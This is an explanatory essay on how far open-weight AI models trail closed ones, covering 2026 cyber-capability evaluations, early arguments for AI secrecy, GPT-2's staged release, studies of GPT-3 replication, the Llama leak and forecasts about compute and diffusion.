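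The lag was longer when the models had to carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier.

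AISI used these results to estimate an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a stall may reflect poor planning over a long task more than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. The tests also do not show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

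AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, but the cost differed. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 70 DeepSeek runs. The extra attempts would shorten the effective lag on tasks where one lucky attempt is enough, but they would help less if the model always got stuck at the same step.

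Kimi K3 soon went further than GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same network on average and finished one run in ten, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

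Estimates of the lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, vary by evaluator. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so on this test it roughly matched a model released about four months earlier. That suggests open models can reproduce at least part of the April jump, but the test is narrow and was run by a competitor that was warning about GLM-5.3's release. Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks in October and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had first seen this level of progress in GPT-5.2, which was by then about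 eight months old.

### Lambert's case for a stable lag

Lambert estimated in February 2026 that open models were a steady six months or so behind closed ones. He thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. Closed developers keep making new kinds of task possible, and open developers keep reproducing them.

Lambert thinks the small size of the gap needs explaining. Many experts expected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pull away because they have far more computing power, data and user feedback than any open developer. He suggests the gap may be small because performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. A closed developer with ten times the computing power would then stay a fixed number of points ahead, even as both added more. With steady progress, that lead would also be a fixed number of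 months, and it would widen only if the ratio of computing power grew.

He expects coding to be an exception, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check automatically whether a program works. The evidence is mixed. Doubleword calculated that the coding lag had fallen to one or two months on a public index, but GLM-5.2 did poorly on PortBench, which is also a coding test. Open models may be close behind on the kinds of programming that public benchmarks cover and further behind on others. In April, Lambert predicted in *Interconnects* that open models would not keep up in every area.

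Most measurements published since February are compatible with a lag of about six months, but they don't show that the lag is stable. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and AISI's estimate of the cyber lag narrowed from its 2025 range, but the lag widened in the 17-benchmark study. These changes are small compared with the differences between tests.

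### The range by type of task

For 2026, the evidence supports a lag of four to six months on familiar public tests, six to ten months on tests whose questions are partly or wholly unpublished, and four to eight months on cyber tasks. An earlier general estimate of four to eight months, from outside data in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, overlaps with all three ranges.

| Type of task | Lag in months | Basis |
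|---|---|---|
| General index | 4 | Epoch AI (2026), average for January to May |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 | 17-benchmark study |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | 17-benchmark study |
| Mixed set with held-out tests | 6–8 | CAISI, two models |
| Short cyber tasks | 4–5 | AISI, two models |
| Long simulated attacks | About 7, or more | AISI, two models |
| Combined cyber index | 6–7 | Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 |
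| Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 | Epoch AI |

The furniture test uses only 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that pace, a model seven months behind would score more than 30 points lower, which is a large difference in practice. A forecast that open models would be "a year behind" in 2026 would be too pessimistic for every row of the table, although the lag on the private benchmarks is close to a year.

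## Early arguments that advanced AI would be kept secret, 2017 to 2022

Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and they exist only because some developers chose to publish them. Between 2017 and 2022, several researchers and OpenAI argued that developers would or should publish less as AI became more powerful. Advice to publish less usually depends on predictions about the effects of publication, which can also be checked.

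### Bostrom on openness now and later

Most leading developers were fairly open when the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the first academic analysis of AI openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines openness as promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. The definition doesn't mention trained weights, so his argument applies to open-weight models only as far as weights give rivals an advantage similar to that from code and published ideas.

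Bostrom thought nearly any increase in openness was desirable in the short run. Copying software costs almost nothing, so publishing it lets more people benefit. Over a longer period, openness might slow research, because companies earn less from ideas they can't keep to themselves. He thought this was a danger mainly if laws or customs forced every developer to be open. A single laboratory that chose to publish would probably speed up progress, and he expected faster progress to do more good than harm.

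He also gave selfish reasons for publishing. Researchers want to build a reputation, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people, and a company may give software away to sell technical support for it. Such motives could keep some AI open even if worries about safety grew.

In the long run, Bostrom was concerned with AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities. His main argument against openness about science and code has five steps:

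1. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the lead.
2. Making an advanced AI safe may take extra time or reduce its performance. Bostrom imagines six months of additional work, or a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.
3. A developer with close rivals may lose its lead by accepting either cost.
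4. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.
5. Openness in the final stages of the race therefore increases the risk of a catastrophe.

Bostrom weighed the risks of openness against several benefits. Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Developers who expect to share the benefits also have less reason to race. Outside experts may notice dangers that a laboratory's own staff overlook, and Bostrom considered this help with safety an important benefit. He judged that a closer race would worsen long-term risk on balance, but he gave no overall verdict on openness. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals. Others gave more weight to the danger of monopoly. In *Clopen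 AI*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement within the AI safety community and wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating power.

Whether openness helps small developers depends on what limits progress. In a simple model from Bostrom, building an advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular one at a rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding each idea, and a group of n researchers has a probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to find all k. If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members, it is about 6.6 times as likely as the lone researcher to find one idea and about 290 times as likely to find three. If the group published every idea except the last, it would lose most of this advantage.

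If computing power is the limiting factor, openness favours whoever can buy the most of it. Bostrom did not know whether this would be the case. So far it looks closer to the truth than the alternative, since training a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The first step of the main argument has held up only partly. Secrecy has not given developers leads long enough to pause safely. OpenAI did not release GPT-5's weights or code, yet the model led Epoch AI's general index for only about three months before Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also closed, passed it. A developer that stopped for six months to work on safety would probably have lost its lead even if nobody had published anything that year. Openness may shorten these leads further.

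Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later. If advanced AI was still far off, early openness would do little harm, because most of what laboratories published would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But a developer that can close whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share. Early openness could also create a custom or commitment that was hard to abandon. Bostrom presented these as possibilities and did not say which was likely.

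### The OpenAI Charter

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of the company's principles, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

The forecast gives no date or size for the reduction, so only its direction and reason can be graded. The direction was right. After GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI published no language model's weights until gpt-oss in August 2025. Its papers also became less informative. The GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method.

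The Charter's forecast gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. The GPT-4 report cited competition as well as safety, and a company that sells access to its models has a commercial motive to keep them private even if they are harmless. OpenAI's later secrecy is therefore at best partial confirmation of the forecast.

### GPT-2 in four releases

The Charter's forecast had its first public test on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the model, which had about 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it did poorly on technical topics and sometimes described fires burning under water.

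OpenAI withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. It feared that people would use the model to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It published a much smaller version instead. OpenAI quoted the Charter's forecast and added that such concerns might grow. It called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

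The company released the rest of the family over the next nine months. Its early posts give slightly lower sizes for the first three models (117, 345 and 762 million parameters) than its later posts. The table uses the later figures.

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Published or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes; larger models shared with partners |
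| August | 774 million | Model agreement for sharing unreleased systems; technical report |
| November | 1,558 million | Code and a detector for GPT-2 text |

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use each model size, how soon others might reproduce it, and whether anyone had misused the smaller model. It thought many organisations could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would achieve little.

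### What the partner studies found

OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger models. Some partners received the model under a licence and others received an interface for generating samples, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's final report on the project, led by Solaiman.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles from among the model's outputs, as OpenAI acknowledged in August, so the test did not measure the model alone. A later Cornell survey compared three sizes of the model on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model's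 lead of only 0.19 points over the 774-million-parameter model made OpenAI more willing to release it.

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone was doing it. The University of Oregon studied bias in GPT-2, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning.

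OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but a website needs much higher accuracy. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written and the detector was also right about 95% of the human ones, it would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500. More than four in five flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system might need accuracy of 99.9% or more.

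OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company admitted that it could not know of every threat.

This finding is weak evidence about the full model, which OpenAI had kept from the public for the whole period. If the smaller versions were too weak to be useful to spammers, we would expect a lack of misuse whether or not the full model was dangerous. The finding therefore doesn't show whether withholding the full model prevented harm or was unnecessary.

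The partners also depended on OpenAI for their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access to unreleased models. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### Objections from researchers who favoured release

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academic researchers in language processing had reacted mostly negatively to the February announcement. He did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but he made a case for release because he thought that side had received too little careful thought.

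Some critics objected more to OpenAI's conduct than to its decision. The digital-rights group EFF didn't say whether withholding the model was correct, but argued that it was risky to hint at dangers without backing them up. That criticism was fair in February, because OpenAI had listed possible abuses and described how one could fine-tune GPT-2 to write product reviews, but the Cornell and Middlebury results came later.

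Some people defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported it mainly because it would help build a habit that AI researchers would need once models became more powerful. The essay also answered people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, an earlier tool for making fakes that society had survived. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

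Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, raised a more practical objection. In *OpenGPT-2*, a post introducing their own version of GPT-2, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to reproduce. They wanted to give other researchers a full-size model to build on and, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, to show that such work did not require a rich, elite laboratory.

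### Replications and the value of delay

OpenAI expected others to reproduce GPT-2. In February 2019, it predicted that its release strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

By August, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, none of which had publicly released a full-size version. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a June 2019 account by the outside programmer Connor Leahy, describes weeks of trouble with poorly documented software for Google's specialised chips. Leahy later decided not to publish his weights. He explained in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy could save someone much of the computing needed to build a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

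Gokaslan and Cohen, by contrast, released the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter model between OpenAI's August release and its final one, which Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates to 5 November. OpenAI had not published its training text, so the students had built a substitute called OpenWebText. Four years later, other researchers were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

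Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 by August, and by November other organisations had released models larger than OpenAI's. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

The forecast that a delay would provide time was right in a limited sense. At least six months passed between the announcement and the students' release, and researchers used the time to study credibility, propaganda and detection. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. It is much less clear that the delay prevented any harm.

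Several groups could have published a full-size model by August but chose not to. Their cooperation, more than technical difficulty, made the delay last as long as it did. It ended when two students decided to publish.

### The forecast that other laboratories would follow

In August 2019, OpenAI predicted that staged release combined with sharing among partners was "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Some early decisions by other developers supported this. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release a large version of its GPT-2-based chatbot. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of Grover, a model that wrote and detected fake news. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

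These examples came within a few months of the GPT-2 announcement, when the controversy was at its height. Releasing a model one size at a time, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, did not become standard practice. Meta, for example, published all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day in July 2024. People kept using the name for the more general idea of testing a model before giving it to more people. OpenAI's forecast was therefore right about testing before wider access, but not about releasing models by size.

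### When publication helps attackers

People debating GPT-2 borrowed heavily from computer security. The "zero-day threats" in Howard's title are software flaws that attackers can exploit before anyone has had time to fix them. Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw, wait for a repair, and then publish the details. Publication often favours defenders because it leads to the repair.

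Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that disclosing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders more than attackers, but that AI researchers could not assume the same about publishing their work. Publishing gives knowledge both to people who want to misuse a technology and to people who want to prevent misuse. Which group gains more depends partly on whether a good defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge independently.

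GPT-2 shows how these considerations can conflict. Withholding it had a stronger case because a software company can send every user a fix for a flaw, but nobody can fix readers' tendency to believe plausible text, and a detector with 95% accuracy was not an adequate substitute. But withholding was less useful because more than five groups had reproduced the model within about six months, so a determined attacker with money would not have needed OpenAI's copy. The balance also depends on the attacker, since a spammer without technical skills gains far more from a free download than a government with its own AI researchers does.

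Shevlane and Dafoe recommended that AI research learn from a wider range of sciences and work out rules suited to its own risks. They did not predict that the research would become secret. Their framework helps grade later forecasts because it treats the harm from publication as varying from case to case. A prediction that open models would be dangerous, or harmless, has to specify the likely attackers and the available defences before anyone can check it.

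### Structured access

Earlier debates had treated a model as information that a developer could either publish or withhold. In his 2022 paper on structured access, Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use on the developer's computers without having a copy. The developer can then restrict some uses, watch for abuse and change the rules later. A staged release allows this kind of control only until the final stage, when the weights become permanently public.

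The standard example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through a programming interface in 2020, less than a year after releasing the last version of GPT-2. A few GPT-2 partners had already had similar access, using an interface to sample from the model without receiving its weights. That arrangement was temporary, but OpenAI intended the interface to be the form of release for GPT-3.

When a developer offers a model only through a programming interface, outside researchers can't examine its weights, and the developer decides who may use it. Rivals can still use the interface to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Developers also make money from these interfaces, so their spread is weak evidence that safety arguments persuaded anyone.

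Shevlane called structured access an emerging paradigm, and he was largely right about the strongest models. The best model on Raschka's chosen index in December 2026 was still closed. The American laboratories that led in 2022 now publish less about their best models than they did when Bostrom wrote, and they rarely publish the weights.

The field as a whole did not follow them. Outsiders soon began to copy GPT-3 as they had copied GPT-2, and by 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others were publishing the weights of models only months behind the best closed models. If an open-weight model reaches a dangerous capability six months after a closed one, structured access has delayed the capability's spread by six months. That delay may be valuable, but structured access was meant to keep such capabilities from becoming widely available at all.

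Bostrom's fourth step helps explain why secrecy did not spread further. He worried that at least one of many competing developers would ignore safety. By the same reasoning, at least one is likely to publish. A laboratory can't keep a capability secret by withholding its own model if others can reproduce that capability and have reasons to give it away.

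## From GPT-3 copies to the Llama leak: studies of how capability spreads

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release its weights. Anyone who wanted a similar model without OpenAI's conditions had to train one or wait for someone else to train and release one. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, December 2022), Ben Cottier measured how long each route took, looked for the obstacles, and forecast how open developers would be in later years.

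### Copies of GPT-3

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its weights in every calculation, and took at least 10^23 operations to train. His survey, which ran to September 2022, found thirteen such models, including GPT-3. He also wrote detailed case studies of nine models, two of them clearly weaker than GPT-3. The table shows six models from the survey.

| Model | Developer | Date | Who could get the weights in 2022 |
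|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020 | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | Nobody outside (API only) |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | August 2022 | Applicants, on approval |

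Gopher was the first model to beat GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thought this was unusually fast, because DeepMind had started work on larger language models before OpenAI announced its own. The public learned of Gopher only in December 2021, a year after DeepMind finished training it.

The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which took 23 months. Cottier also treated it as the first equally good model that outsiders could download, which was generous. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and he estimated that hundreds to thousands could get approval. OPT-175B also scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, just inside his limit for "equally good". After readers told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse, he wrote that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication.

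BLOOM had no such restriction on downloads, but it was similar to GPT-3, not clearly better. In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had yet made a clearly better model freely downloadable. By that standard, GPT-3 had already led open-weight models for almost two and a half years. In 2026 Epoch AI measured a lag of about four months.

### Computing cost, skill and secrecy

Cottier concluded that the cost of computing was the biggest cause of delay in copying GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence range of $5 million to $33 million, and that OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, he estimated totals of $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Much of the saving came from a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient. For an average project of this kind, computing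 cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

The volunteer group EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The cloud company sponsoring the group could not supply enough chips, and EleutherAI ended up with a model of 20 billion weights.

Skill was the second obstacle, and money could partly replace it. Cottier estimated that with a computing budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it, because the budget would have covered mistakes.

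Secrecy had a more mixed effect. Developers in all nine case studies published the main details of how they had trained their models, and Cottier guessed that knowing the settings saved an imitator about 8% of the computing cost. Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers, so the most useful thing OpenAI disclosed to them was how well very large language models worked. Cottier's best guess was that this news sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

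Withholding weights mattered much more to people who could not train a model themselves. Once BLOOM was available, a user could rent computers and generate 150 million words in a day for about $240. The same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000. Training was therefore the expensive step, and a single developer could save everyone else that expense by publishing a model's weights.

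Cottier warned that many of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten and that he had studied only one kind of AI. Image generators spread much faster. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion within months of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which suggests that the two-year lag did not apply to every kind of AI.

### Cottier's forecasts, scored

| Forecast | Confidence | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
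| The top three developers will publish less than before | 70% | Right |
| Google will openly release fewer of its best language models | 65% | Right |
| For five years, some developer that wants to spread the technology will match the leaders within a year | 70% | Missed with GPT-4, right since |
| About 20 more organisations will build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 | Not stated | Hard to grade |
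| After about 2027, deliberate release will fall substantially | Over 50% | Not yet due |

The forecast about the top three came true quickly, in March 2023, when OpenAI published a GPT-4 report that gave little information about the model. Google published the weights of leading language models in 2019 and 2021 but kept PaLM private, and Gemini 3 Pro is also closed.

Cottier's forecast that a developer willing to release its weights would be within a year of the leaders is the most valuable of the five, because many people expected the opposite. He named Meta as a candidate. By Epoch's scores, Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4, four months longer than he allowed, but open-weight developers then matched both o1 and GPT-5 within a year. The forecast runs until late 2027, and on present evidence it will probably end up mostly right.

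Cottier based his figure of 20 organisations on a rough calculation, starting from the ten or so that had built GPT-3-like models in a little over two years. He expected better training methods to cut the cost to a third, which might let ten times as many organisations afford to build one. He then reduced the resulting 100 to 20 because skilled people were scarce. Checking the figure requires knowing how much computing power each developer used, which many no longer disclose. His definition also excludes models that use only some of their weights at a time, a design that DeepSeek adopted.

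He also forecast that deliberate release might end after 2027 even if other developers kept up with the leaders, because those developers could decide that publishing had become too dangerous.

### The Llama leak

One of Cottier's calculations was borne out within three months. DeepMind researchers had found in 2022 that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Using DeepMind's formula, Cottier estimated that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would match GPT-3's performance using about 1.05 × 10^23.

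On 24 February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a family of four models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta trained the 13-billion-weight version on a trillion tokens and reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. That version was small enough to run on a single graphics card.

Meta offered Llama's weights to researchers, who had to apply and agree not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted them publicly online. The arrangement was easy to defeat because each approved researcher received a complete copy, and only one had to break the rules. Cottier had left leaks out of his study because none seemed to have mattered so far, although he listed them as a subject for further research and expected theft to become more tempting.

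In mid-March a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, which showed how cheaply outsiders could adapt the smallest Llama. The group paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples of instructions and answers from one of its models, then spent less than $100 on computing to fine-tune Llama on them. In a blind comparison, five members of the group preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's model 89 times.

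The $600 covered only the last step, since Meta had already paid to train Llama. The evaluation was also small, and the judges had built one of the two models. It measured which answers the judges preferred, and people can prefer a confident answer that is wrong. Other groups made bolder claims. Vicuna's developers, for example, said their model, also fine-tuned from Llama, reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

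### "We have no moat"

These fine-tuned models inspired the best-known forecast of the period, an internal Google document that an anonymous person had shared on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the document's writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, who had circulated it inside the company in early April.

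Sernau forecast that neither Google nor OpenAI would win the AI race, because open-source developers were "lapping" them. Drawing on projects like Alpaca, he argued that if volunteers could improve a small model in days for a few hundred dollars, a company that spent months on a huge one would fall behind. He also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

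Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they consulted. But the programmer Simon Willison, writing on the day it appeared, called it the most interesting thing he had seen about language models in a while. He added that the analysis would stand even if the document turned out to be fake (Willison, 2023, *Leaked Google document*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, according to Techyes.

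The memo was wrong about the quality of open models in April 2023. GPT-4 was already on sale, and open-weight models were still more than a year from matching it. The memo correctly forecast, without giving a deadline, that open models would get close to closed ones. The gap is now a matter of months, but open models had still not overtaken closed ones by December 2026.

Sernau's claim about customers has done worse. Research co-written by Frank Nagle, who studies the digital economy, found that closed models accounted for about 80% of use even though they cost six times as much on average, according to MIT Sloan. If that price difference held across all the use he counted, closed models would have received about 96% of the money. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and soon caught up, so similar performance was evidently not enough for most buyers.

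The share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter shrank in early 2026, which gives the memo more support. This data covers only one service, whose users can switch models easily, so it is not directly comparable with Nagle's figure. It does suggest that any moat is weaker when customers can change supplier by editing a line of code.

### What imitation can and cannot copy

Three weeks after the memo became public, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the claim that cheap copies had nearly caught up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of imitation data and the strength of the starting model. They used a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and Llama models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

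The researchers took most of their data from conversations that people had already posted online. They used about 50,000 from one collection after cleaning it, and added about 27,000 answers from a public dataset and 10,000 from chat servers. For a narrower experiment, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia.

About 70 paid raters compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On automatic tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, models trained on the broad collection did no better than the Llama models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

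The raters had been responding largely to style. In one example, both models answered a technical question about machine learning with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was completely wrong. A rater without expertise, or without time to check, could easily miss the difference. The Alpaca comparison had the same weakness.

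Starting from a larger model improved results, but adding more imitation data barely helped. In the narrow experiment, models trained on factual questions soon approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning can easily copy a particular skill, but that copying everything would take an enormous and varied dataset. They thought open developers would gain more by training better base models, the models that pre-training produces.

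That advice fits what happened next better than the memo does. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 because Meta trained a far larger model, spending far more than a volunteer could afford. The leading open-weight models of 2026 also come from companies that train their own.

If Lambert is right, distillation explains much of how open models have kept up since the 2023 study. Its results are compatible with this, because newer models start from much stronger bases, and Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to be useful in that case. But anyone who took the study's title to mean that distillation would never matter was wrong. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion weights, too small to settle what a much stronger one could learn.

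Both forecasts missed part of what made open models competitive. Sernau saw that a good free base model would let many people build on it quickly, but he underestimated how much such a model would cost to build. The Berkeley researchers recognized that the base model was decisive, but their experiments could not show how much distillation would add once open developers had a strong one.

### Access and performance effects

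Falling training costs make it less certain that the expense of better base models will leave open developers behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how falling costs affect both large and small spenders. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues model the performance p that a developer gets from an investment i in computing as p = f(i), where f reflects both the price of hardware and the efficiency of training methods. Over time, hardware gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so the same performance costs less. They call this the access effect. The same investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

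A hypothetical example shows how the two work together. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold every two years, and each tenfold increase in efficiency or spending adds 10 points to a model's score. A large company keeps its training budget at $100 million, a smaller one at $10 million and a university laboratory at $100,000.

| Year | Cost of scoring 80 | Large company | Smaller company | Laboratory |
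|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | $10 million | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | $1 million | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 6 | $100,000 | 110 | 100 | 80 |

The cost of training a model that scores 80 falls a thousandfold, and eventually even the laboratory can afford it. But the large company is as far ahead in year 6 as it was at the start, so cheaper training spreads each capability without narrowing the leader's lead.

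The lead grows if the leader also spends more. Doubling its budget over the first two years would raise its score by 3 points, to 93. The smaller company gains 5 points a year, so it would be 2.6 years behind instead of two. Pilz and colleagues expected leads to widen in this way for at least the near future, because the biggest spenders were raising their budgets fastest and had stopped sharing their best methods.

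A ceiling on performance has the opposite effect. If no model could score above 100, the large company would stop improving in year 4 and the smaller one would catch up in year 6. Some tasks have a real ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which computers already did with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. In other cases only the test has a ceiling, as with the mathematics problems on which DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 tied.

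The main prediction, that the largest spenders would reach new capabilities first and others would follow, has held up well. The 2026 cyber results fit this pattern, with GLM-5.3 coming months after Claude Mythos Preview. There is less evidence for the predicted widening of the gap between them, since the lag roughly halved after GPT-4.

Cheaper training alone does not explain such short lags. At the rate in the example, costs fall by only 44% in six months, so a developer six months behind the leader would have to spend $56 million for every $100 million the leader spent. If the gap in computing power is as large as Lambert thinks, open developers must be saving money in other ways, such as distillation or learning from published methods. Cottier expected computing power to remain the largest obstacle to diffusion. It still determines which developers reach a capability first, but it has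 delayed the others much less than it did with GPT-3.

### Companies that give their models away

Pilz and colleagues assumed in their example that people can use only the models they train themselves. They then discussed exceptions, including Llama 2, whose weights Meta released for research and commercial use in July 2023. In the table above, one such release would matter more than six years of falling costs, because if the large company published its model in year 0, the laboratory would immediately have a model that scored 80.

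This development was the hardest to predict from studies of training costs, because it depended on what rich companies wanted. Cottier came closest to predicting it. He expected poorer researchers to remain frustrated at their lack of access, and thought a wealthier developer would give them access, either out of generosity or because it accepted their complaint. He had seen this with OPT-175B and BLOOM, whose developers explicitly presented them as a response to closed models. Both appeared about two years after GPT-3, when giving away a similar model meant losing little competitive advantage.

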